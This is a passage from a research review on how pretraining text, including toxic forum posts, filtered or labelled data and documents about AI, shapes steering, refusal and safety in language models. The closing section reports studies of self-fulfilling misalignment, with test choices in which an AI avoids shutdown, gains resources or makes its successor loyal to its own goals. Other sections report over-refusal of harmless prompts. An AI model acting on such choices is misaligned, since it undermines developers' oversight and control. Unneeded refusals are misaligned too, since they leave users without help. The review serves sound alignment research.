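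The drop probably occurs because mistakes on a rare sequence add little to the average error, so learning a separate direction for that sequence barely reduces the error. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might represent toxicity along directions that it also uses for unrelated, more common concepts. Strong steering against toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

### Adding forum text to Olmo-1B

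The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the anonymous forum 4chan. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), which tests rewriting such posts to remove their toxicity, describes the 4chan dataset as 4 million discussions from a board notorious for racist and sexist remarks.

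Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the amount of forum text so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models with different random seeds for each proportion. These proportions are large compared with GPT-2's training data, for which *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of documents scored at least 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

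The forum text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard tests stayed between 51% and 52%. The models also became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of forum text rose to 25%.

To examine the representations, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head. They used 8,960 statements about 13 demographic groups from the Toxigen dataset, with toxicity labels from human raters. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% forum text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This difference is small, but the model with forum text also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and the steering method relies on the best heads. Because the comparison covers only two models, it doesn't show how much the average varies between training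 runs.

### Steering at equal cost

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the outputs of the 30 chosen heads along their toxicity directions while the model generates text. Li and colleagues tried three strengths and compared them with prompting the model to be respectful and unbiased. The models continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings designed to draw out toxic continuations. An automatic rater scored the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

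The last column of the table gives the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as its predictions get worse.

| Model and treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompted | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
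| 10% forum text, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text, prompted | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% forum text, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with forum text was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model, lowering its Toxigen score to 16.3 and the clean model's only to 36.3. The steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models.

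Comparing the two models under strong steering would exaggerate the benefit of the forum text, because strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with forum text and by only 0.28 in the clean model. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the model with forum text and strong steering for the clean model, which gives them similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The model with forum text still does much better on Toxigen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but it has no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3.

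The two tests may disagree because of the steering directions, which apparently came from probes trained on Toxigen statements and so may best fit the kind of toxicity in that dataset.

The benefit evidently isn't limited to steering, since prompting gave a similar result without visibly increasing loss. Asking for respectful output hardly changed the clean model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts, but it cut the score of the model trained on the added text from 46.1 to 24.8.

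Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts automatically optimised to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model with 10% forum text. With so few prompts, a gap of 7.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the second model's loss had also increased more.

These results support the view that pretraining can make later distinctions harder to train more than the view that it can make them impossible. Strong steering more than halved the clean model's toxicity on both tests, so a shortage of toxic text increased the side effects of detoxification without preventing it. But loss on web text is a coarse measure of those side effects. For example, it would barely change if a steered model stopped discussing minority groups altogether.

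### A large gain for one kind of post-training

Steering does not change the model's weights, so Li and colleagues also tried ordinary post-training. They used general instruction datasets for supervised fine-tuning and UltraFeedback, a general dataset of ranked answers, for preference optimisation. In each table cell, the first number is the Toxigen score and the second is the Real Toxicity Prompts score.

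| Forum text in pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 / 28.0 | 38.9 / 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 / 26.2 | 33.9 / 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 / 25.8 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 / 25.8 | 26.9 / 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 / 26.4 | 29.3 / 16.0 |

With preference optimisation, including 10% forum text in pretraining lowered the final Toxigen score from 38.9 to 27.5 and more than halved the score on the other test. The loss was almost the same in both cases (2.71 and 2.73), so damage to the model's general predictions doesn't explain the improvement.

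Adding forum text did little to help supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered toxicity on Toxigen by about 12 points in the model with 10% forum text and about 2 points in the clean model, but most of that difference only made up for the first model's higher starting toxicity. Li and colleagues don't explain why the two methods differ. One possible reason is that a preference pair includes a rejected answer, which training can push the model away from, while supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate.

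Both kinds of post-training worked best with 10% to 15% forum text. Steering worked best at 10%. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the level of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

### From clearer representations to better control

Li and colleagues propose that adding toxic text to pretraining gives toxicity a less entangled direction, which allows cleaner edits and therefore better control. They measured entanglement only in the tiny transformer. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which doesn't establish how entangled the direction is, because a probe can separate toxic from harmless statements perfectly along a direction that overlaps heavily with the one for anger or slang. Measuring the cosines between these directions in each of the Olmo models would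 test the explanation more directly.

The paper's own results suggest that better detection of toxicity does not always make a model easier to steer. The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity up to 25% forum text, but steering was most effective at 10%.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap within single models. They tested a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each one to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount. In every model, the direction that best detected the property differed from the one that best steered it.

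Suppose, for example, that toxic and harmless statements differ on average by 1 along each of two coordinates, and that the variance within each kind is 0.1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second. The standard formula for the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives (10, 0.1). The second coordinate is so noisy that the probe gives it almost no weight, so steering along the probe's direction would barely change it, even though it makes up half of the average difference between the two kinds of statement. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, steering consistently worked better when its direction was closer to the plain average difference, which is (1, 1) in this example.

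Whether steering works also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B that were over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa predicted steering success better by applying the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final layer's activations into words, to the activations at earlier layers. Steering worked best for concepts where this produced the right word at some layer. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.86 to 0.91, partly because some concepts scored close to zero on both.

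Li and colleagues ran a rough version of this check. They listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the model whose training data was 25% forum text. The second count is higher, as expected, but the counts are too small to establish much.

Separability partly predicts how well a behaviour can be controlled. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used d′, the measure in Laubrock's study of authorship, on 36 datasets of behaviours to measure how well the activations for each behaviour and its opposite separated along the line between their averages. Steering was stronger and more reliable for behaviours with a higher d′. Higher probe accuracy in Olmo-1B therefore makes better control more likely, but it can't establish that less entanglement was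 the cause.

### What else the forum text changed

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so adding forum text increased the total training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. To check whether the extra training mattered, they compared checkpoints that had seen equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 31.2% with no forum text to 32.8% with 20% forum text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. They report this comparison only for MMLU, not for steering or preference optimisation.

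Besides being more toxic than web pages, forum posts are shorter, more informal and more conversational, and any of these three properties might help a model respond to a prompt or to preference training. Adding the same amount of polite forum text to the pretraining data of another set of models would separate the effect of toxicity from that of conversational style.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a similar control to study bias. Deleting the toxic sentences from a small training corpus made the model less biased and slightly worse at its tasks. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the toxicity itself had contributed to the bias. The experiment did not test whether either deletion made the model easier to control.

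### How often a fact must appear

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that frequency affects representation. The researchers studied factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map, Ws + b, from the activations s for the subject (Miles Davis) to the activations from which the model produces the answer (trumpet).

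The researchers tested each map by using it to edit the model's activations. With a good map for instruments, for example, they can edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model names the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that succeed is the map's causality score. Unlike probe accuracy, this score measures whether the linear structure can be used to change the model's answers.

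Causality correlated strongly with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the pretraining text (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 in GPT-J's and 4,000 in OLMo-1B's. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens, 2% of the full run, already had good linear maps.

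A model can also answer correctly without such a map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, but only 44% of edits to that relation succeeded. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the pretraining data only about 21 times on average. A developer who tested the model's answers would conclude that it had learned the relation well, and then find the relation hard to edit.

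This supports the link between frequency and control more directly than the probes in Olmo-1B do, but the evidence is correlational because Merullo and colleagues counted words in existing corpora and did not add or remove any. Common relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, may also be simpler or have more distinctive answers than rare ones. The thresholds for relations between two names don't apply to toxicity, which depends on tone and context.

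### What filtering does to detection

In an earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed toxic text instead of adding it. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text, excluding documents above various toxicity scores, and then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The models pretrained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity.

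The loss of text can't explain the whole effect, although removing text of any kind might weaken a model. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic 8% of the text, the resulting model recognised toxicity better than any of their other models on every dataset they tried.

The differences were modest. A related experiment used the Pile, a mixed collection of text. Removing its large web crawl, one of the sources with the most toxic text, lowered the score on one difficult hate speech test from 88.7 to 85.3. Still, fine-tuning all of these models on the full set for the task did not close the gap. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether a larger set would have closed it.

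*IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduces toxicity with the opposite approach to exposing a model to toxic text. It identifies the tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The paper reports up to three times less toxicity than methods such as preference optimisation achieved.

### Medicine and refusal

If a model must read about a subject before it can learn to handle it selectively, filtering should make this harder for other subjects too. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else.

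The results depended on the filtering method. When the filter removed only medical words and phrases from the pretraining text, the model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. When the filter removed whole documents, the model learned the rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

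Rathi and Radford argue that the success with medicine doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, but a toxic remark may consist entirely of familiar words that are toxic in combination. As evidence, they found that linear probes on the filtered models could separate medical from other text almost as well as before, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

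Similarly, a model that had read nothing about poisons might easily learn to refuse every question about them. But it would probably struggle to refuse questions about poisoning people while answering questions about poisoning rats, because telling them apart requires knowledge of the subject that the filter removed.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested refusal itself in a closer parallel to the forum experiment. Six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B each finished pretraining on a different 500 million tokens of text. One copy's text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, all six copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference optimisation for general helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the copy that had finished on ordinary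 web text, but by only 24 in the copy that had finished on the harmful material.

Imitation of refusals in the pretraining text is unlikely to explain the result. Another copy was trained on discussions of how AI should behave, which contained more explicit refusals, and it gained no consistent protection. A test on Pythia-1B found an effect in the same direction as the main result, although the models in that test started with different refusal rates.

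The copy that had ended on harmful material also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Lu and colleagues describe what it retained as a broad tendency to refuse. Their experiment is therefore evidence that harmful text in pretraining changes the effect of later training, but not that it makes control more precise. Their main experiments did not examine the models' representations, so we can't tell from them whether a clearer feature for harm was responsible.

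### Whether the result would hold at scale

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full forum experiment on a larger model or with another concept. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied text about AI and found effects that lasted through post-training. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a separate channel for steering into a 3-billion-parameter model, which is a different idea.

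Lu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that small additions would matter in a model with a long pretraining run. Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to checkpoints that had already been trained on 49 billion, 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens. On the full set of test prompts, the protection against lost refusals shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 3.0 to about 0.5.

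Whether adding toxic text would help larger models depends on whether its share of the training data or its absolute amount matters. The Olmo-1B model with 10% forum text was trained on about 2.2 billion tokens of it. A model trained on 4 trillion tokens would get as much toxic text if it made up less than 0.06% of the total, and a filter could easily miss that much. If the absolute amount matters, as the thresholds for facts suggest, large models may already represent toxicity distinctly and would gain little from more. If features compete for limited room and the share matters, adding toxic text could help large models too. The forum experiment can't show which matters, because the share and the amount rose together.

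## Experiments that filter, rewrite or label harmful text

The forum experiment by Li and colleagues changed how much toxic text a model was trained on without altering the text itself. Developers can also keep harmful text and label it as harmful. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 124 million parameters. The researchers used a classifier to score every sentence of the pretraining text for toxicity, then put one special token before each acceptable sentence and another before each toxic one. The model learned to predict each sentence given its token. To generate acceptable text, the researchers prompted the model with the token for acceptable sentences.

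This method, called conditional training, lowered the average toxicity of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with the labels only during fine-tuning, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, produced more toxic text. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the models may partly have learned the classifier's quirks. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from toxic text without imitating it by default.

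### Scoring, rewriting, refusing and marking

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with several other changes to the pretraining text of 1.7-billion-parameter models. The researchers first had a GPT-4 model score a sample of web pages for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 5. Two classifiers that needed less compute, one of them trained on these scores, then scored the rest of the text. The researchers kept the higher of the two scores for each page, to miss as little harmful text as possible.

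Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. One page contained little more than a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota and an invitation to comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism. This rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

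The researchers rewrote pages with scores of 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher, which made the refusals less tied to one format. They also turned the dialogues into moral education articles written like ordinary educational web pages.

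Finally, they added a special marker token for potentially unsafe content. They inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in harmless text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

The marker makes the distinction between harmful and harmless text explicit. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns this distinction only as far as it helps predict the next word, and instructions for a poison may read much like instructions for a cleaning product. Once the text contains markers, the model has to predict those too. Its best estimate of the probability that a marker comes next is 0.05 times the probability that the passage is harmful, or 2.5% for a passage with an even chance of being harmful. Estimating whether the passage is harmful therefore helps the model's predictions at every position in the text.

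Training on the marker also encourages the model to represent the distinction between harmful and harmless text in a form that is easy to read from its activations. A transformer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activations with that token's output vector. Learning to predict the marker therefore amounts to training a linear probe for harm, while the rest of the network adjusts to make the probe more accurate.

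One weakness is that the model can often predict a marker from earlier markers rather than from the passage's content. Harmless text never contains markers, so a single one is enough to identify the passage as harmful. At a rate of 5%, the first one appears after about 20 tokens on average.

Maini and colleagues also used the marker while the model generated its answers. Their procedure, SafeBeam, develops several candidate answers at once. At each step it discards the half of the candidates for which the model gives the marker the highest probability of coming next, then keeps the most likely of the rest. The model's estimate of harm thus affects its answer directly, even if it was never trained to act on that estimate.

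### What each change contributed

Before any post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of a set of harmful prompts, and the model pretrained on the altered text completed 11%. After post-training that included refusals, every model complied with almost no plain harmful requests. The researchers therefore compared the models again after fine-tuning them on mathematics problems, which tends to erode refusals.

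| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| All web text, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The full method, including the marker | 8.4% |

Removing all harmful text made the model less safe than keeping all of it, which agrees with the forum experiment. The later rows are harder to interpret because refusal dialogues provide some information about which requests are harmful but also train the model to refuse. The fall from 33.6% to 25.1% therefore doesn't show that harm became easier to detect.

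When Maini and colleagues used the marker for harmful text only in fine-tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% when they used it in pretraining. This fits the view that it's easier to teach a model a distinction early in training. But pretraining also supplied far more marked text than fine-tuning did, so we can't tell whether the stage or the amount of text made the difference.

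The evidence is mixed on whether these models refuse only harmful requests. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found no loss of helpfulness. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested Maini and colleagues' released model on other harmless prompts, and it refused 33.2% of them. When they gave the same base model their own post-training, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but the model also answered more of the harmful requests. Nearly half of the mistaken refusals therefore depended on the post-training data, much as in Kim and Kim's experiment with the wording of refusals.

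### When to introduce the altered text

Some of the same researchers then asked whether the timing of these changes matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began on safe text only. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and marked passages after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. The conclusions here come from the study's second version, from February 2026, and differ from those of the first.

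The researchers trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text using each model's final activations. The probes performed better the earlier the altered text had entered training. This advantage was slight without the marker and much clearer with it, as one would expect if predicting the marker trains a linear probe.

The models ranked differently on how safely they behaved. Under ordinary sampling, in which the model draws each token from its most likely candidates, the safest base models were those first given the altered text after 20% or 60% of training. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after post-training. With SafeBeam, however, the model given the altered text from the start of training was the safest.

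A base model can thus separate harmful from harmless text more clearly than another and still behave less safely, so a developer who chose among base models by their probe scores could choose the wrong one. The reversal under SafeBeam suggests why. SafeBeam uses the model's estimate of harm at every step, so a more accurate estimate leads to safer answers. In ordinary sampling, the marker is just another token the model might produce, and its probability need not affect the choice of other words. Clearer separation can help a developer make a model safer, but only if some later step connects it to what the model writes.

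The reversal may also have a simpler explanation. Marked passages are still harmful text, and the model that started at 0% had the most practice at continuing them. SafeBeam would suppress such continuations, but ordinary sampling would not. Sam and colleagues suggest instead, without testing it, that safety text introduced too early competes with the learning of basic language and produces shallow rules.

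Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point is confounded with the amount of altered text. A model that starts on the altered mixture at 0% of training trains on it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion. The researchers reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of altered text. So more is not always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best regardless of when training on it begins, just as 10% forum text was best for steering. The models also differed in knowledge. Accuracy on trivia questions was 12.7% for the model that started at 0%, 10.0% for the one that started at 20%, and about 6% for the other two, perhaps because the rewritten pages preserve facts that the safe text lacks.

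Under ordinary sampling, models that started early, at 0% or 20%, complied slightly more often with harmless requests from a general instruction dataset. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. Few requests in such a dataset resemble harmful ones, so this is a weaker test of selectivity than asking about rat poison.

### A larger comparison with equal amounts of text

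Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues removed the confound in a study of 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 500 billion tokens. They wrote a list of values for an AI assistant and had a language model write comments in the assistant's voice on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments judged the preceding passages by those values and averaged 53 tokens. Half of the commented text was harmful and half was harmless.

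One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while another trained on them only in midtraining, together with the documents they referred to. The researchers had both models learn to predict exactly the same tokens, then gave both the same post-training.

The effect of timing depended on the behaviour. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, early comments reduced the choice of risky options by 19 percentage points more than late ones did. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist pressure to answer harmful requests. Ordinary post-training includes many examples of refusing, so pretraining may matter less for this behaviour. Without the early comments, post-training on the same examples did not improve choices in the dilemmas.

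The early comments improved results on the dilemmas only when the post-training answers came from a similar process and expressed the same values. As in the timing study, what the model had learned in pretraining affected its behaviour only once something connected the two. The dilemma scores are limited because the researchers compared the probabilities of two fixed options and did not let the models answer freely.

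A smaller experiment in the same study bears more directly on whether a model must learn from harmful text to judge it. At 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers kept the comments and left the harmful documents as context for them, but stopped training the model to predict those documents. Its score on a test of the listed values fell close to that of a model that had never seen any comments. Comments on only harmful or only harmless documents also worked less well than comments on both. It seems that the model needed practice predicting harmful text as well as judgments of it, and that the judgments had to cover both harmful and harmless text.

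### When the aim is ignorance

Filtering has worked much better for dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the midtraining text and kept those classified as harmless.

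The filtered models scored at chance on a test of the removed subject that measured the probability they assigned to each possible answer. Their scores on unrelated tests did not visibly drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of technical papers from the filtered field. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as attempts to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

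This seems to contradict the finding that removing harmful text makes a model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one concerns knowledge and the other propensities. Knowing which mutation makes a virus spread more easily depends on precise facts found in a small number of documents. A model that never reads those documents can't work out the facts from the rest of its text, and fine-tuning has to supply them one by one. An insult requires no rare facts, so a model trained on filtered text can still produce one, but it lacks the examples of what to avoid.

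The developer also has different aims in the two cases. A developer who filters out weapons knowledge wants the model to lack those facts, and it does no harm if the model confuses one pathogen with another. But a model has to recognise toxic behaviour in order to avoid it. In both cases filtering leaves the model less able to draw distinctions within the removed material, which serves the first aim and works against the second. The two results therefore support the same account of what pretraining text does.

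O'Brien and colleagues also ran their tests on the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose training data had been filtered to remove harmful text in general rather than text on a particular subject. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This makes it less likely that different tests explain the contrast, though the models also differed in size and training.

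The filtered models lacked particular facts, but they could still interpret biology text. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The experiment therefore supports the hard-limit version of the thesis only in the narrow sense that no training method can bring out a fact missing from both the earlier and the later text. Restoring facts that the later text did contain took a very large number of examples, which supports the weaker version, that gaps in pretraining make later learning harder but not impossible.

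Filtering knowledge also seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the gap was smaller for smaller models. According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering knowledge works less well if it starts late, whereas the models in the timing study often behaved more safely after a delay.

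### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Knowledge and behaviour cannot always be separated, because a model may be able to infer what a filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Statements ran either forwards, from a drug to its effect, or backwards, from an effect to a drug that causes it. They counted only backward statements about dangerous effects as harmful, since a patient may need to know that a drug can cause heart failure, while a request for a drug that causes it suggests a plan to hurt someone.

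A model with 135 million parameters was pretrained on text without any of the harmful statements, and then taught to refuse harmful questions. It refused them when asked directly, but when given the opening of the answer, it named a suitable drug up to 30.6% of the time. The forward statements contained the necessary facts, and the harmless backward statements had presumably taught the model how to reverse them.

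Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did worse than removing them, at 43.0%. This result limits the case that *Safety Pretraining* makes for rewriting. A warning that a certain drug causes heart failure still states the fact, and the context helps only if the model attends to it when it answers.

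Technical knowledge may be easier to remove in practice than in this artificial world, where each harmless fact is one short step from a harmful answer. The details of a pathogen are less likely to follow from ordinary biology. But a more capable model can combine more facts, so it could infer more of what the same filter removed.

### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the text and adds regular safety labels. They split each document at sentence boundaries into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labeled each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as violence for the unsafe ones, and they inserted the label directly after the passage. They ended the document after an unsafe label, so the model also learned to stop there. They used the same format in post-training, where the model labels the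 request before it answers and then labels each part of its answer.

Putting a verdict after each passage avoids two weaknesses of the random marker. A marker may come before the harmful words it is meant to flag, and once it appears, it reveals that the whole text is harmful. A safe verdict on one passage doesn't reveal whether the next one is harmful. Because the verdicts are part of the model's normal output, the method also works with ordinary sampling, without a procedure like SafeBeam.

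In the artificial world, verdicts reduced the rate of harmful answers from 30.6% to 7.6%, with 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions. The training text contained the same facts as the filtered text, so the improvement came from teaching the model to judge what it had written.

Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared a model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with one trained on them only in post-training, measuring how well each judged whether answers were safe.

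| Verdicts used in | Unsafe answers detected | Share of "Unsafe" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 91.2% | 94.9% |

For every 100 unsafe answers, the model with verdicts in both stages missed about 9 instead of 20, but it wrongly flagged about 5 safe answers instead of 2. It made fewer mistakes overall. However, it may have caught more unsafe answers partly because it was more likely to label any answer "Unsafe", and the two figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from better discrimination. A measure such as d′, which Laubrock used to separate sensitivity from a general preference for one answer, would show this.

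The model first trained on verdicts in post-training still detected four in five unsafe answers, so post-training alone can teach most of this distinction. Pretraining supplied a wider range of examples, so its advantage is better evidence for a difference in how much training the distinction requires than for a limit on what post-training can teach.

Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Verdicts in pretraining helped at every size, but models pretrained without them improved quickly as size increased. Larger models may learn the distinction from the smaller number of examples in post-training. If so, the researchers suggest, adding verdicts to only a later part of the pretraining text might preserve much of the benefit.

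Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a different trend for values. The advantage of early over late comments in the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Post-training can use labelled examples to show a model how to recognise unsafe text, but the dilemmas test behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. In those situations, the larger model depended more on what it had learned early in pretraining. The comparison covers only two model sizes, each trained on a different amount of text, so it can't show whether that dependence would keep growing in commercial models.

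## Whether what pretraining instils survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves as they want. They may add another round of reinforcement learning, and customers may fine-tune the result. Altering the pretraining text is of little use if this later training removes what the model gained from it.

Later training could remove a model's ability to make a distinction, or only its tendency to act on it. For example, a model might be able to tell requests about poisoning people from requests about poisoning rats, and usually refuse the ones about people. If later training stops the refusals but leaves the ability intact, a little more training might restore the old behaviour. Most studies of persistence score a model's answers, so they measure tendencies.

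### Pretraining on text about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn to predict such behaviour from AI, and then behave that way itself when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary text. For another, they removed about 9% of the pretraining data by using a list of terms to filter out text about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two received ordinary text plus machine-written documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the data. AI systems in high-stakes situations took misaligned actions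 in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two actions to choose from. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. 2,671 of the questions came from articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbook chapters, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

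| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions matter most because a model could have learned the answers to the others from documents about the same situations. On the held-out questions, documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices just as much as on the others, while documents about misaligned AI had no effect. Adding good examples also reduced misaligned choices much more than removing bad ones did. One reason may be that the documents about aligned AI often describe the AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, so they show both options.

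All four models then received the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the models were instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on documents about aligned AI.

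This is good evidence that the tendency survived, but the post-training was a mild test. Its safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material, and few dealt with how an AI should act when it could deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why the model trained on aligned AI became slightly more misaligned during post-training. The mismatch also means little in the post-training data opposed the tendency or could have replaced it.

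### An unexpected improvement

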